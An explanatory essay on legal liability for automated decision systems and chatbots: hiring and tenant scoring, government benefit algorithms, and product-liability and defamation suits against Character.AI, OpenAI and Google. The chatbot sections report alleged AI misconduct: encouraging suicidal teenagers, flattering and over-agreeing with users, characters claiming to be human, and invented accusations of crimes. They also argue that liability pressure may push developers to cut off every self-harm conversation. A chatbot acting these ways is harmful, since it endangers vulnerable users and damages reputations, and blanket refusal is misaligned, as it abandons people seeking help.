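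In June she had also allowed claims under California law. Workday argued that its liability should depend on its customers' liability, but *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that she held a supplier directly responsible for its own part in hiring. Someone suing a developer under California law would therefore not have to prove a case against each employer first, and the claim would survive even if the Supreme Court later accepted the Justice Department's view of Title VII.

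In September 2026, the claimants asked her to certify nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. They cited a Workday witness's testimony that employers received over 356 million applications through the company's recruiting product in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. Any large pool of applicants will include some with long runs of rejections, because people who keep getting rejected also keep applying, so 100 rejections in a row is less striking than it looks at that rate.

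Workday opposed certification on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three features in dispute, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says the claimants describe the same silence and rejection from nearly 500 employers that had not enabled a feature as from 112 that had.

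If the last point is accurate, it is a serious problem for the claimants, because it suggests that they can't learn anything about the software from rejections alone and need to compare how it rated older and younger people. Workday says the claimants' expert did not do this because the data contained no ages. Graduation years might substitute for ages (Mobley's CV shows that he left college in 1995), but somebody would have to collect them for a great many applicants. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

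### Tenants and patients

The same question arose about housing in *Louis v. SafeRent*. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a long record of paying her rent on time and a housing voucher that would cover most of it. A landlord turned her down after SafeRent's software gave her a low score. She and another applicant alleged that the software put Black and Hispanic tenants at a disadvantage by relying heavily on credit history and ignoring the vouchers. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in July 2023 a federal judge allowed the main disparate impact claims to proceed.

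The parties settled without SafeRent admitting wrongdoing, and in November 2024 the court approved a payment of about $2.3 million. For five years, SafeRent may not score voucher holders unless an independent expert has validated the scoring. Damages for one tenant might not have changed the product, as the settlement did, and a landlord could only have stopped using the score.

In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving the hospital. The families allege that the insurer used the estimates to cut off payment against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the program guides care planning and doesn't make coverage decisions.

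The best-known allegation is that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, because patients who appeal win about nine times in ten. But the complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so their success rate doesn't establish the overall error rate. If 100,000 patients lost their payments, 200 appealed and 180 of them won, we would know of 180 wrong denials, but not how many of the other 99,800 were wrong. Whatever the true error rate, an insurer could still save a lot of money by refusing valid claims if hardly anyone contests them.

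In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents had said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so the contract claim depends on whether they did. A company can break that promise without any intent to harm a patient.

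### Three governments that accused their own citizens

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who claimed childcare benefit as fraudsters. It demanded back a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no explanation of why the model had given a family a high score. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the country's data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

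Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed formula, not a learned model. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had told the benefits agency. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and truthfully report no income for the other half. The formula would assign her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

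In 2013, Michigan began using a computer system called MiDAS, which applied fixed rules to find mismatches in unemployment claims. For nearly two years it issued many findings of fraud with no human review, and the people accused owed penalties of up to four times the benefits they had allegedly been overpaid. The state later re-examined about 22,000 of the fully automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong.

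| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Partly a learned model | One fixed formula | Fixed rules |
| People | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | About 40,000 accused of fraud |
| Money | At least €30,000 in compensation for each victim | A$1.76 billion in debts cancelled, including A$751 million already collected | About $21 million refunded, plus a $20 million settlement |
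| Who answered for it | The cabinet resigned, and the tax authority paid fines | An inquiry found 12 officials in breach of the public service code | The state reassigned the agency's director |

Punishments for individuals were light everywhere. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won an election two months later and stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case, partly because the Dutch state is immune from prosecution. In Australia, a royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice as early as 2014 that the averaging was probably unlawful without new legislation. Two of the 12 officials were former department heads who had already left and so could not face workplace sanctions. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly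 misused their powers.

The Australian case suggests that learning is not what disperses blame, because the scheme ran for over four years even though anyone could have checked its formula by hand. In all three countries the government made people prove their innocence, treated the computer's output as sufficient, and gave them too little help to challenge it. The Dutch model was also only one of several causes of the harm. Some of the worst-treated families came to the authority's attention because human investigators suspected their childminding agency, and the rule about repaying the whole year came from officials and judges.

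The error was harder to find in the Dutch model because the model was learned. After an Australian woman took her case to the Federal Court, the government conceded in 2019 that it could not base a debt on averaging alone, which undermined hundreds of thousands of other debts. The Dutch model had no comparable rule to remove, and an official looking at a single family could not have said what the model had got wrong. But people had chosen to use citizenship as an input and to withhold the reasons for the model's results from reviewers, and those decisions were as traceable as Australia's formula. The comparison therefore offers little evidence that nobody can answer for what a learned system does. It does give officials a strong reason to record who decided what.

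### Getting an explanation

People need to know how a decision was made before they can contest it. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions made solely by automated means that seriously affect someone, and gives that person a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Companies can try to avoid these rules by dividing the work between them. In a German case, a lender refused a woman credit because of her score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. If that was right, SCHUFA didn't have to give her an explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

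In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA, Workday and SafeRent all argued much the same thing, that their customers made the decisions, and EU and US judges have been unwilling to excuse a supplier on that ground. The EU ruling applies less clearly where a human reviewer gives the score real but limited weight.

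In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of her credit score. The scoring company called its method a trade secret. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a clear account of which of her data it had used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. The scoring company did not have to give her its formula, and the formula alone would not be enough because she couldn't understand it. If the company believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she can see.

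That is about as much as anyone can reasonably ask of a learned system, since a developer can rerun a model with altered data even if nobody understands how it works. It also addresses the difference between a company that cannot explain a decision and one that refuses to. But an explanation to one person rarely exposes discrimination. The woman with the career gap might learn that two more years of continuous work would have got her an interview, but not that 36% of women passed compared with 50% of men.

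The United States has no general equivalent, so people have relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds only the government. Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and dismissed some who did badly. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, and an error in one teacher's data could affect other teachers' scores. In 2017, a federal judge rejected most of the teachers' claims but allowed one to go to trial, because teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. The district settled, paid the teachers' union $237,000 in legal fees and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

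In 2013, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk for reoffending. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the program's method because it was secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court upheld the sentence. The court held that Loomis could check the answers about himself that went into the program, and that the score had not determined his sentence. It also required future reports to carry written warnings about the program's limits, including its secrecy.

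The two cases are legally compatible because a Houston teacher could lose a job largely on the score alone, while the Wisconsin judge had other reasons for the sentence. The distinction is less convincing in practice, because checking the inputs doesn't show whether a program weighs them sensibly, and a judge who has read "high risk" can't easily know how much it influenced the decision. The distinction also gives organizations a reason to keep a human nominally in charge, as SCHUFA tried to do by arguing that the lender made the decision.

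### Cases that never reach a court

The SafeRent and Houston cases settled before a court tested the software. Even when a case continues, courts often let companies file technical documents under seal, which limits what the public learns. These cases are therefore much better evidence of whom a claimant may sue than of how often automated decisions are wrong.

These lawsuits also overrepresent harms that people notice. Australians and Michiganders received letters demanding money they didn't owe, and Dutch parents had to sell their belongings. A job applicant whom software ranks 300th receives a rejection email or nothing, and has no reason to suspect discrimination. People can detect disparate impact only by comparing whole groups, and the company usually holds the records they need. If it never recorded applicants' ages, perhaps nobody can make the comparison. Fewer people may look for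 discrimination if a biased algorithm outrages them less than a biased recruiter does, as Bigman and colleagues mostly found. The 15,000 people in the Workday collective joined because a court sent out notices. Workday now wants them removed because they can't show that its software ever scored them.

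## Chatbots and the law of defective products

When a chatbot contributes to a user's death, the family rarely has evidence that anyone at the company intended harm. American families have therefore relied mainly on product liability, which doesn't require proof of intent. Judges developed this law for physical products such as bottles and lawnmowers, and are now deciding how much of it applies to chatbots.

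### Manufacturing, warning and design

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, like a single bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. The manufacturer is liable for harm the crack causes, however good its inspections were. This rule is hard to apply to a chatbot because every user gets the same model, flaws included. A claimant might argue that the real design is the rules a developer publishes for its chatbot, so a conversation that breaks them is defective in the same way as the cracked bottle. But a court could answer that the design is the trained model itself, which worked exactly as built.

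A product has a warning defect if its maker fails to tell people about a foreseeable danger that they wouldn't notice for themselves. The developer of a learned system can't warn people about behaviour it hasn't discovered. A general warning that its chatbot makes mistakes won't lead a parent to suspect that the chatbot might encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts.

A design defect is a flaw in how the product was conceived, so it affects every copy. The chatbot lawsuits focus on design defects, and courts have two main tests for them.

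Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Jurors can apply this test to a chatbot without understanding neural networks, which helps claimants. But people's expectations of chatbots are vague and keep changing. The test also protects people less as a danger becomes better known. Once everyone knows that chatbots flatter their users, a company can argue that users expected the flattery.

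Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh a design's dangers against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer design the company could have used. In many states the claimant has to identify that alternative. In California, since 1978, a claimant has only had to show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that learned systems may not fit this analysis, because no particular piece of programming produces a particular reply. This is a serious problem if the proposed alternative is a better-trained model, since nobody can be sure what else retraining would have changed. It matters much less if the alternative is ordinary software around the model, such as an age check, a session time limit,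 or a filter that ends some conversations.

### Ending a conversation about self-harm

An example with invented numbers shows how the risk-utility test might apply to such a filter. Each year, a chatbot has a million conversations that mention self-harm. Most are with students, worried parents or grieving friends, but in 10,000 the user is in real danger. The chatbot gives a helpline number and continues the conversation. In 40 cases a year, its replies lead to a death or serious injury that would not otherwise have happened.

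One alternative is to end every conversation that mentions self-harm. Another is to end only those in which the user describes a plan or asks about methods, and to connect those users to a crisis line. This narrower filter ends 50,000 conversations, 8,000 of them with people in danger.

| Design | Harmed by the chatbot's replies | Harmed by being cut off | Total | Harmless conversations ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
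| Keep talking | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| End every conversation | 0 | 60 | 60 | 990,000 |
| End the most dangerous ones | 10 | 5 | 15 | 42,000 |

Ending every conversation does more harm than good, so a claimant who proposed it should lose. The narrower filter prevents 25 deaths or serious injuries. If it costs $5 million a year to run, that is $200,000 for each death or serious injury prevented, plus 1,680 people interrupted needlessly. A jury would probably find the original design defective.

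The result depends heavily on how many people the chatbot harms by cutting them off. If the narrower filter harmed 35 people that way instead of 5, the total would be 45 and the original design would be safer. Psychiatrists could disagree about this figure in good faith, and the developer holds most of the conversations that might settle it, so it matters who has the burden of proof.

A developer that installed the narrower filter would probably owe nothing for the 15 injuries that remained. In design cases, the risk-utility test works much like the Hand formula, so victims bear the remaining harm as they do under negligence, even though lawyers call product liability strict.

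### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial characters, in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months, mainly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and that his mental health and schoolwork declined. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

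The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. Character Technologies argued that its app was not a product, partly because software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 she held that the app was a product so far as the alleged defects lay in its design and not in the ideas or expressions within it. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?*, list the design choices that Garcia complained of:

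- The characters had human mannerisms.
- The app did not confirm users' ages.
- Users could not exclude indecent content.
- Users had no way to report problems.

The conversations may have been what hurt Sewell, but Judge Conway reasoned that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

The line between design and content is clear for the missing age check, which is ordinary software, but much less clear for the mannerisms. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, gives examples from the complaint, such as characters that stuttered to seem nervous or insisted they were real people. A character that says it is a real person is expressing an idea, even though its tendency to say so comes from the design. In a learned system, the same training produces both how a chatbot speaks and what it says, so a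 company could use the judge's distinction to argue that almost any complaint about a chatbot's behaviour is about content.

The defendants also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Judge Conway let Character Technologies invoke its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining why a model's words should count as speech. Denying that a chatbot has intentions may therefore weaken its developer's free-speech defense, because words that nobody meant look less like speech. But a reader's right to receive a text may not depend on whether anyone meant it.

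According to the complaint, the founders of Character Technologies developed a chatbot while working at Google and wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety policies. They left and started the company, which later ran its model on Google's cloud computers. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license the model, and rehired the founders.

Under Florida law, a component supplier is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in building it into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology for the model and that the app could not have run without Google's specialised computing services. Judge Conway found this enough for the claim to continue. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which requires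 actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. To show that Google knew, Garcia cited, among other evidence, research by Google's own employees into the dangers of its models.

Google said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Judge Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct.

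The judge refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately, and the parties settled in January 2026. No appeals court reviewed her rulings, so other courts may follow them but don't have to.

### The ChatGPT cases in California

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that OpenAI already had the technology to end dangerous conversations and used it to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If they can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that a safer design was not feasible, though it could still argue that cutting off a distressed teenager is more dangerous than blocking a request for copyrighted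 material.

On the day they sued, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards, which it hoped to improve, can become less reliable in long conversations. This problem is typical of learned behaviour, and it is a reason to have a separate filter that doesn't depend on how the model behaves after several hours.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to TechSpot, it blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" and noted that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. The argument about unforeseeable use is weak because manufacturers have to allow for misuse they can foresee, such as people standing on chairs, and a company that forbids a question evidently expects some users to ask it.

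The argument about causation is stronger. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the death, although there are exceptions. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The Raines will have to show that Adam would probably have lived if OpenAI had designed ChatGPT differently, and his earlier mental health will be part of that dispute.

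On 3 February 2026 a judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 others. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The judge paused all 12 cases until one judge could take charge of them. Grouping the cases lets the families share evidence and avoids contradictory rulings, but it can delay a family whose case is further along.

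The plaintiffs' request to the court covered eight of the cases. Five of those concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two involve minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs complain that ChatGPT remembered intimate details, imitated empathy and agreed with users too readily. In one case, the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to the GPT-4o model, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

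OpenAI describes ChatGPT in the grouped cases as "a software-based service". If a court agrees, strict product liability may not apply. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* also includes negligence claims, which can be brought against service providers too. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that this classification would decide the litigation. In earlier social media cases, one California judge called Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge considered separately whether each disputed feature was a product. The second approach makes more sense for chatbots, because an age check works the same way whatever the company calls the whole system.

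The litigation is growing faster than it is moving towards trial. In late July 2026, nearly a year after the Raines sued, the judge was only beginning to plan how about two dozen cases would proceed, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Four more private suits followed on 14 October, the same day that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI misled people about how safe its products were, so their cases depend less on whether ChatGPT is a product.

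Some related cases are in federal court, including one over a murder-suicide. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause that case because of a similar one in state court, but he refused, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The ruling decided only where the claims could proceed.

In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is more plausible than in the Raine case, because a company has less reason to expect a user's conversations to end in an attack on strangers. But the victims, like the pedestrian hit by the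 delivery robot, never agreed to any terms of use and had no chance to protect themselves.

### Objections to treating conversation as a product

Two people sued the publisher of an encyclopedia of mushrooms after they relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that product liability covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas, and worried that liability would deter authors. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished these from the encyclopedia because pilots use them like an instrument. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

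A chatbot that gives wrong advice about a mushroom resembles the encyclopedia, but a chatbot can also remember a boy's secrets and talk to him every night, which no book can do. A court can judge those functions without ruling on any idea the chatbot expresses. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit product claims to such functions, but not to reject every claim.

Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The law fits chatbots poorly because the company's own system composes the replies. Character.AI lets users invent characters, but Garcia alleged that even those characters relied mainly on the company's programming and training data.

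The best objection is that lawsuits may make developers too cautious. If a chatbot encourages someone to die, the family may find the transcript and sue, but if it refuses to talk and a lonely person gets worse, there will probably be no lawsuit because there is little evidence. A developer that thinks only about liability might therefore have its chatbot end every conversation that mentions self-harm, which is the worst of the three designs in the example. A legislature could reduce this danger by protecting developers that follow tested crisis procedures, as long as someone keeps checking whether those procedures work.

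### When the money runs out

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Such a filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are generally paid first, and injured people share what remains with other unsecured creditors. If $10 million remained and unsecured claims totaled $100 million, each creditor would receive 10% of their claim.

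The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney had already agreed to buy or license some of the assets unless someone made a better offer. A sale on these terms generally gives the buyer the technology but not the seller's debts to people already injured. Bankruptcy courts allow this because buyers pay more for assets without lawsuits attached, which leaves more money for creditors.

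Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had won the platform in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. That is about a quarter of the compensation the jury set for one death and one serious injury in the *Benavides* case against Tesla. Other assets and insurance may add to the money available, but the sale shows how little a chatbot company can be worth by the time it has to compensate its victims.

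Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should have paused the sale to find out whether the company built its models on data it had no right to use. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia raised the same concern in November. Character.AI says the buyer will receive user data, except data from under-18s. A longer investigation might have protected users better, but Jones acknowledges that the assets could lose value in the meantime, leaving less for injured families.

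A claim against a richer company can matter more than one against the chatbot's maker. If the maker went bankrupt, a family with a claim like Garcia's could still sue Google as the maker of a component, because bankruptcy does not normally halt lawsuits against other defendants. The family would have to prove that Google did what Garcia alleged, which no court has decided.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to create a federal product liability claim for AI. It has not become law and will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless Congress passes it first. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, developers would be liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and unreasonably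 dangerous products. Injured people, state attorneys general, and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court.

A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. If the delivery robot's developer went bankrupt, the pedestrian could recover from the courier company for the developer's mistake. This rule would give deployers a good reason to buy from developers with enough money or insurance. But it would not have helped users of Character.AI, because the same company built and ran the system.

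The bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited liability, and states could keep or pass stronger protections. It would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, as long as the lawsuit began afterwards. Companies could fairly object that they had no chance to take precautions or buy insurance for the new rules. The bill's very broad definition of AI covers "symbolic models" and other algorithmic methods, so it would probably include software with fixed rules, like the programs behind Robodebt and MiDAS. Congress could settle whether a chatbot is a product, but it could not override the First Amendment, so companies could still argue that a chatbot's replies are protected speech.

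### The European directive

The European Union has settled more of these questions by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device, in the cloud or as a subscription service, so OpenAI could not avoid the directive by calling ChatGPT a service. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business. Individuals can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data.

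Information is still not a product, according to the directive's preamble. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice rejected a claim by an Austrian woman who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. A chatbot company may argue that its chatbot's harmful replies are like that advice. Claimants will do better if they complain about the chatbot's functions, such as memory and flattery, or its lack of age checks, as in *Garcia*.

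A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, the needs of the group it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. So if the software in Matthias's lift had learned to close the doors on people, the maker could not escape liability by arguing that the software had learned this on its own.

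Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or updates under their control. The delivery robot's shortcut came from an update, so its developer could not argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. In some situations the court must presume that part of the claim is true unless the company proves otherwise.

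| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose the evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
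| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both |

The last of these could help most with learned systems. It matters more in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, than in Ireland, where it is enough to show that the fact is more likely than not. Even so, the family of a teenager who died by suicide would need evidence that the chatbot's design probably contributed to the death. They would not get a presumption just because the model is hard to understand.

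Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Developers will surely invoke this defence for emergent misbehaviour. But the court must consider the general state of knowledge, not what the company itself knew, and the relevant period continues for as long as the company controls the product. A developer that keeps updating a chatbot can't rely on what researchers knew when the chatbot was first released. Member states can also restrict the defence in some circumstances, and Finland and Luxembourg had excluded it entirely under the old directive.

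Germany's cabinet approved a bill to write these rules into German law in December 2025. If a state misses the deadline of 9 December 2026, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company and may have to rely on older national law. Products already on the market by that date stay under the old rules, so the directive will not govern a claim over a 2025 chatbot conversation.

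### The directive that Europe dropped

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, such as negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between EU governments and the Parliament. Technology companies had lobbied against it, and the Commission was trying to reduce regulation. Some critics thought the new Product Liability Directive made it unnecessary.

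The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. If a courier company's software rejects a woman for a job, she has no product liability claim because she has suffered no injury, property damage or loss of data. She may have claims under data protection or discrimination law, but to claim that the developer was careless, she must prove it under her own country's rules, without the presumption of causation that the Commission had proposed.

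## Claims that depend on a state of mind

Product liability lets a family sue a chatbot company without proving what anyone there was thinking. Some other civil claims are less forgiving. A public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the publisher knew a statement was false or seriously doubted it. A trader who wants to escape a mistaken contract may have to show that the other side knew about the mistake. If software made the statement or the contract, a company can answer that none of its people knew anything. (Companies can say the same under criminal hacking law, which requires intent.)

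When a claim depends on a state of mind, judges have looked for a person whose knowledge counts, asked whether someone had warned the company, or decided the case on a ground that doesn't require proof of knowledge.

### Fault in defamation

Defamation is a false statement of fact, made to a third person, that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, the claimant must also prove fault, which for a private person usually means negligence. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the cases that followed it, public figures have had to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence.

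Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Recklessness here requires real doubts, not just carelessness. The term does not refer to spite, so a newspaper that hates a senator but honestly believes a false story about him has not acted with actual malice.

If the publisher is an organisation, the claimant must prove what the particular people responsible for the publication knew. At a newspaper, a reporter and an editor read a story before it appears, but nobody at a chatbot company reads a reply before the user does.

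### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT first said it could not open the link. After more questions, it produced a summary containing an invented accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters still sued OpenAI in Georgia.

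In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. First, she held that the summary was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could be wrong, and the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) that if such disclaimers are enough, no plaintiff will win a case like this. That would be too generous to the companies, since many people rely on chatbots despite the warnings.

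Second, Walters had not proved fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would make things up. Judge Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which would amount to strict liability. Her objection is sound, but a court could still ask whether it was reasonable to release the chatbot in that condition. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Goldman notes that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard, so it will nearly always meet it.

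Walters also counted as a public figure and had no evidence of actual malice. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT made mistakes, but nobody there knew that it would produce this statement about Walters. Before the ruling, a commentary from the think tank AEI predicted that if arguments like these succeeded, suing an AI company for defamation might become "a fool's errand", especially for public figures.

Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. The case was a poor test of the law because the story had only one reader, who didn't believe it, and caused no damage. A trial court's ruling also does not bind courts elsewhere.

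Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says that, unlike Walters, it suffered losses because readers believed a false statement. It noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers allegedly said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The company alleges that Google's AI cited sources that did not contain the claim. If the court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, the company may need to prove only negligence, not that anyone at Google knew the statement was false. Wolf River sued in state court in March 2025, and Google then moved the case to federal court. No court appears to have decided yet whether Google is liable.

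### After someone complains

Walters might have done better if he had complained to OpenAI and ChatGPT had then repeated the story. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says this happened to him with Google. He had already sued Meta over its AI in April 2025, and they settled that August. The Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) sets out his allegations against Google, which he has not yet had to prove.

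| Date | What Starbuck alleges |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Google's chatbot Bard falsely links him to a white supremacist. He complains on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and an employee contacts him |
| February 2024 | He complains on X again. The employee writes that she tried to help, failed and has resigned |
| 31 July and 12 August 2025 | He writes to Google, and its legal department receives both letters |
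| 14 August to 17 October 2025 | Google's AI makes the 22 statements he is suing over, including false reports of sexual assault and criminal convictions |

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that letters to its lawyers did not show what the people responsible for the AI's output knew. Judge Adams refused in July 2026. She said she could not rule out that the people responsible were in the legal department, since running such a tool "is certainly a team effort". She distinguished *Walters* because that court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, and because Walters had given OpenAI no comparable warning.

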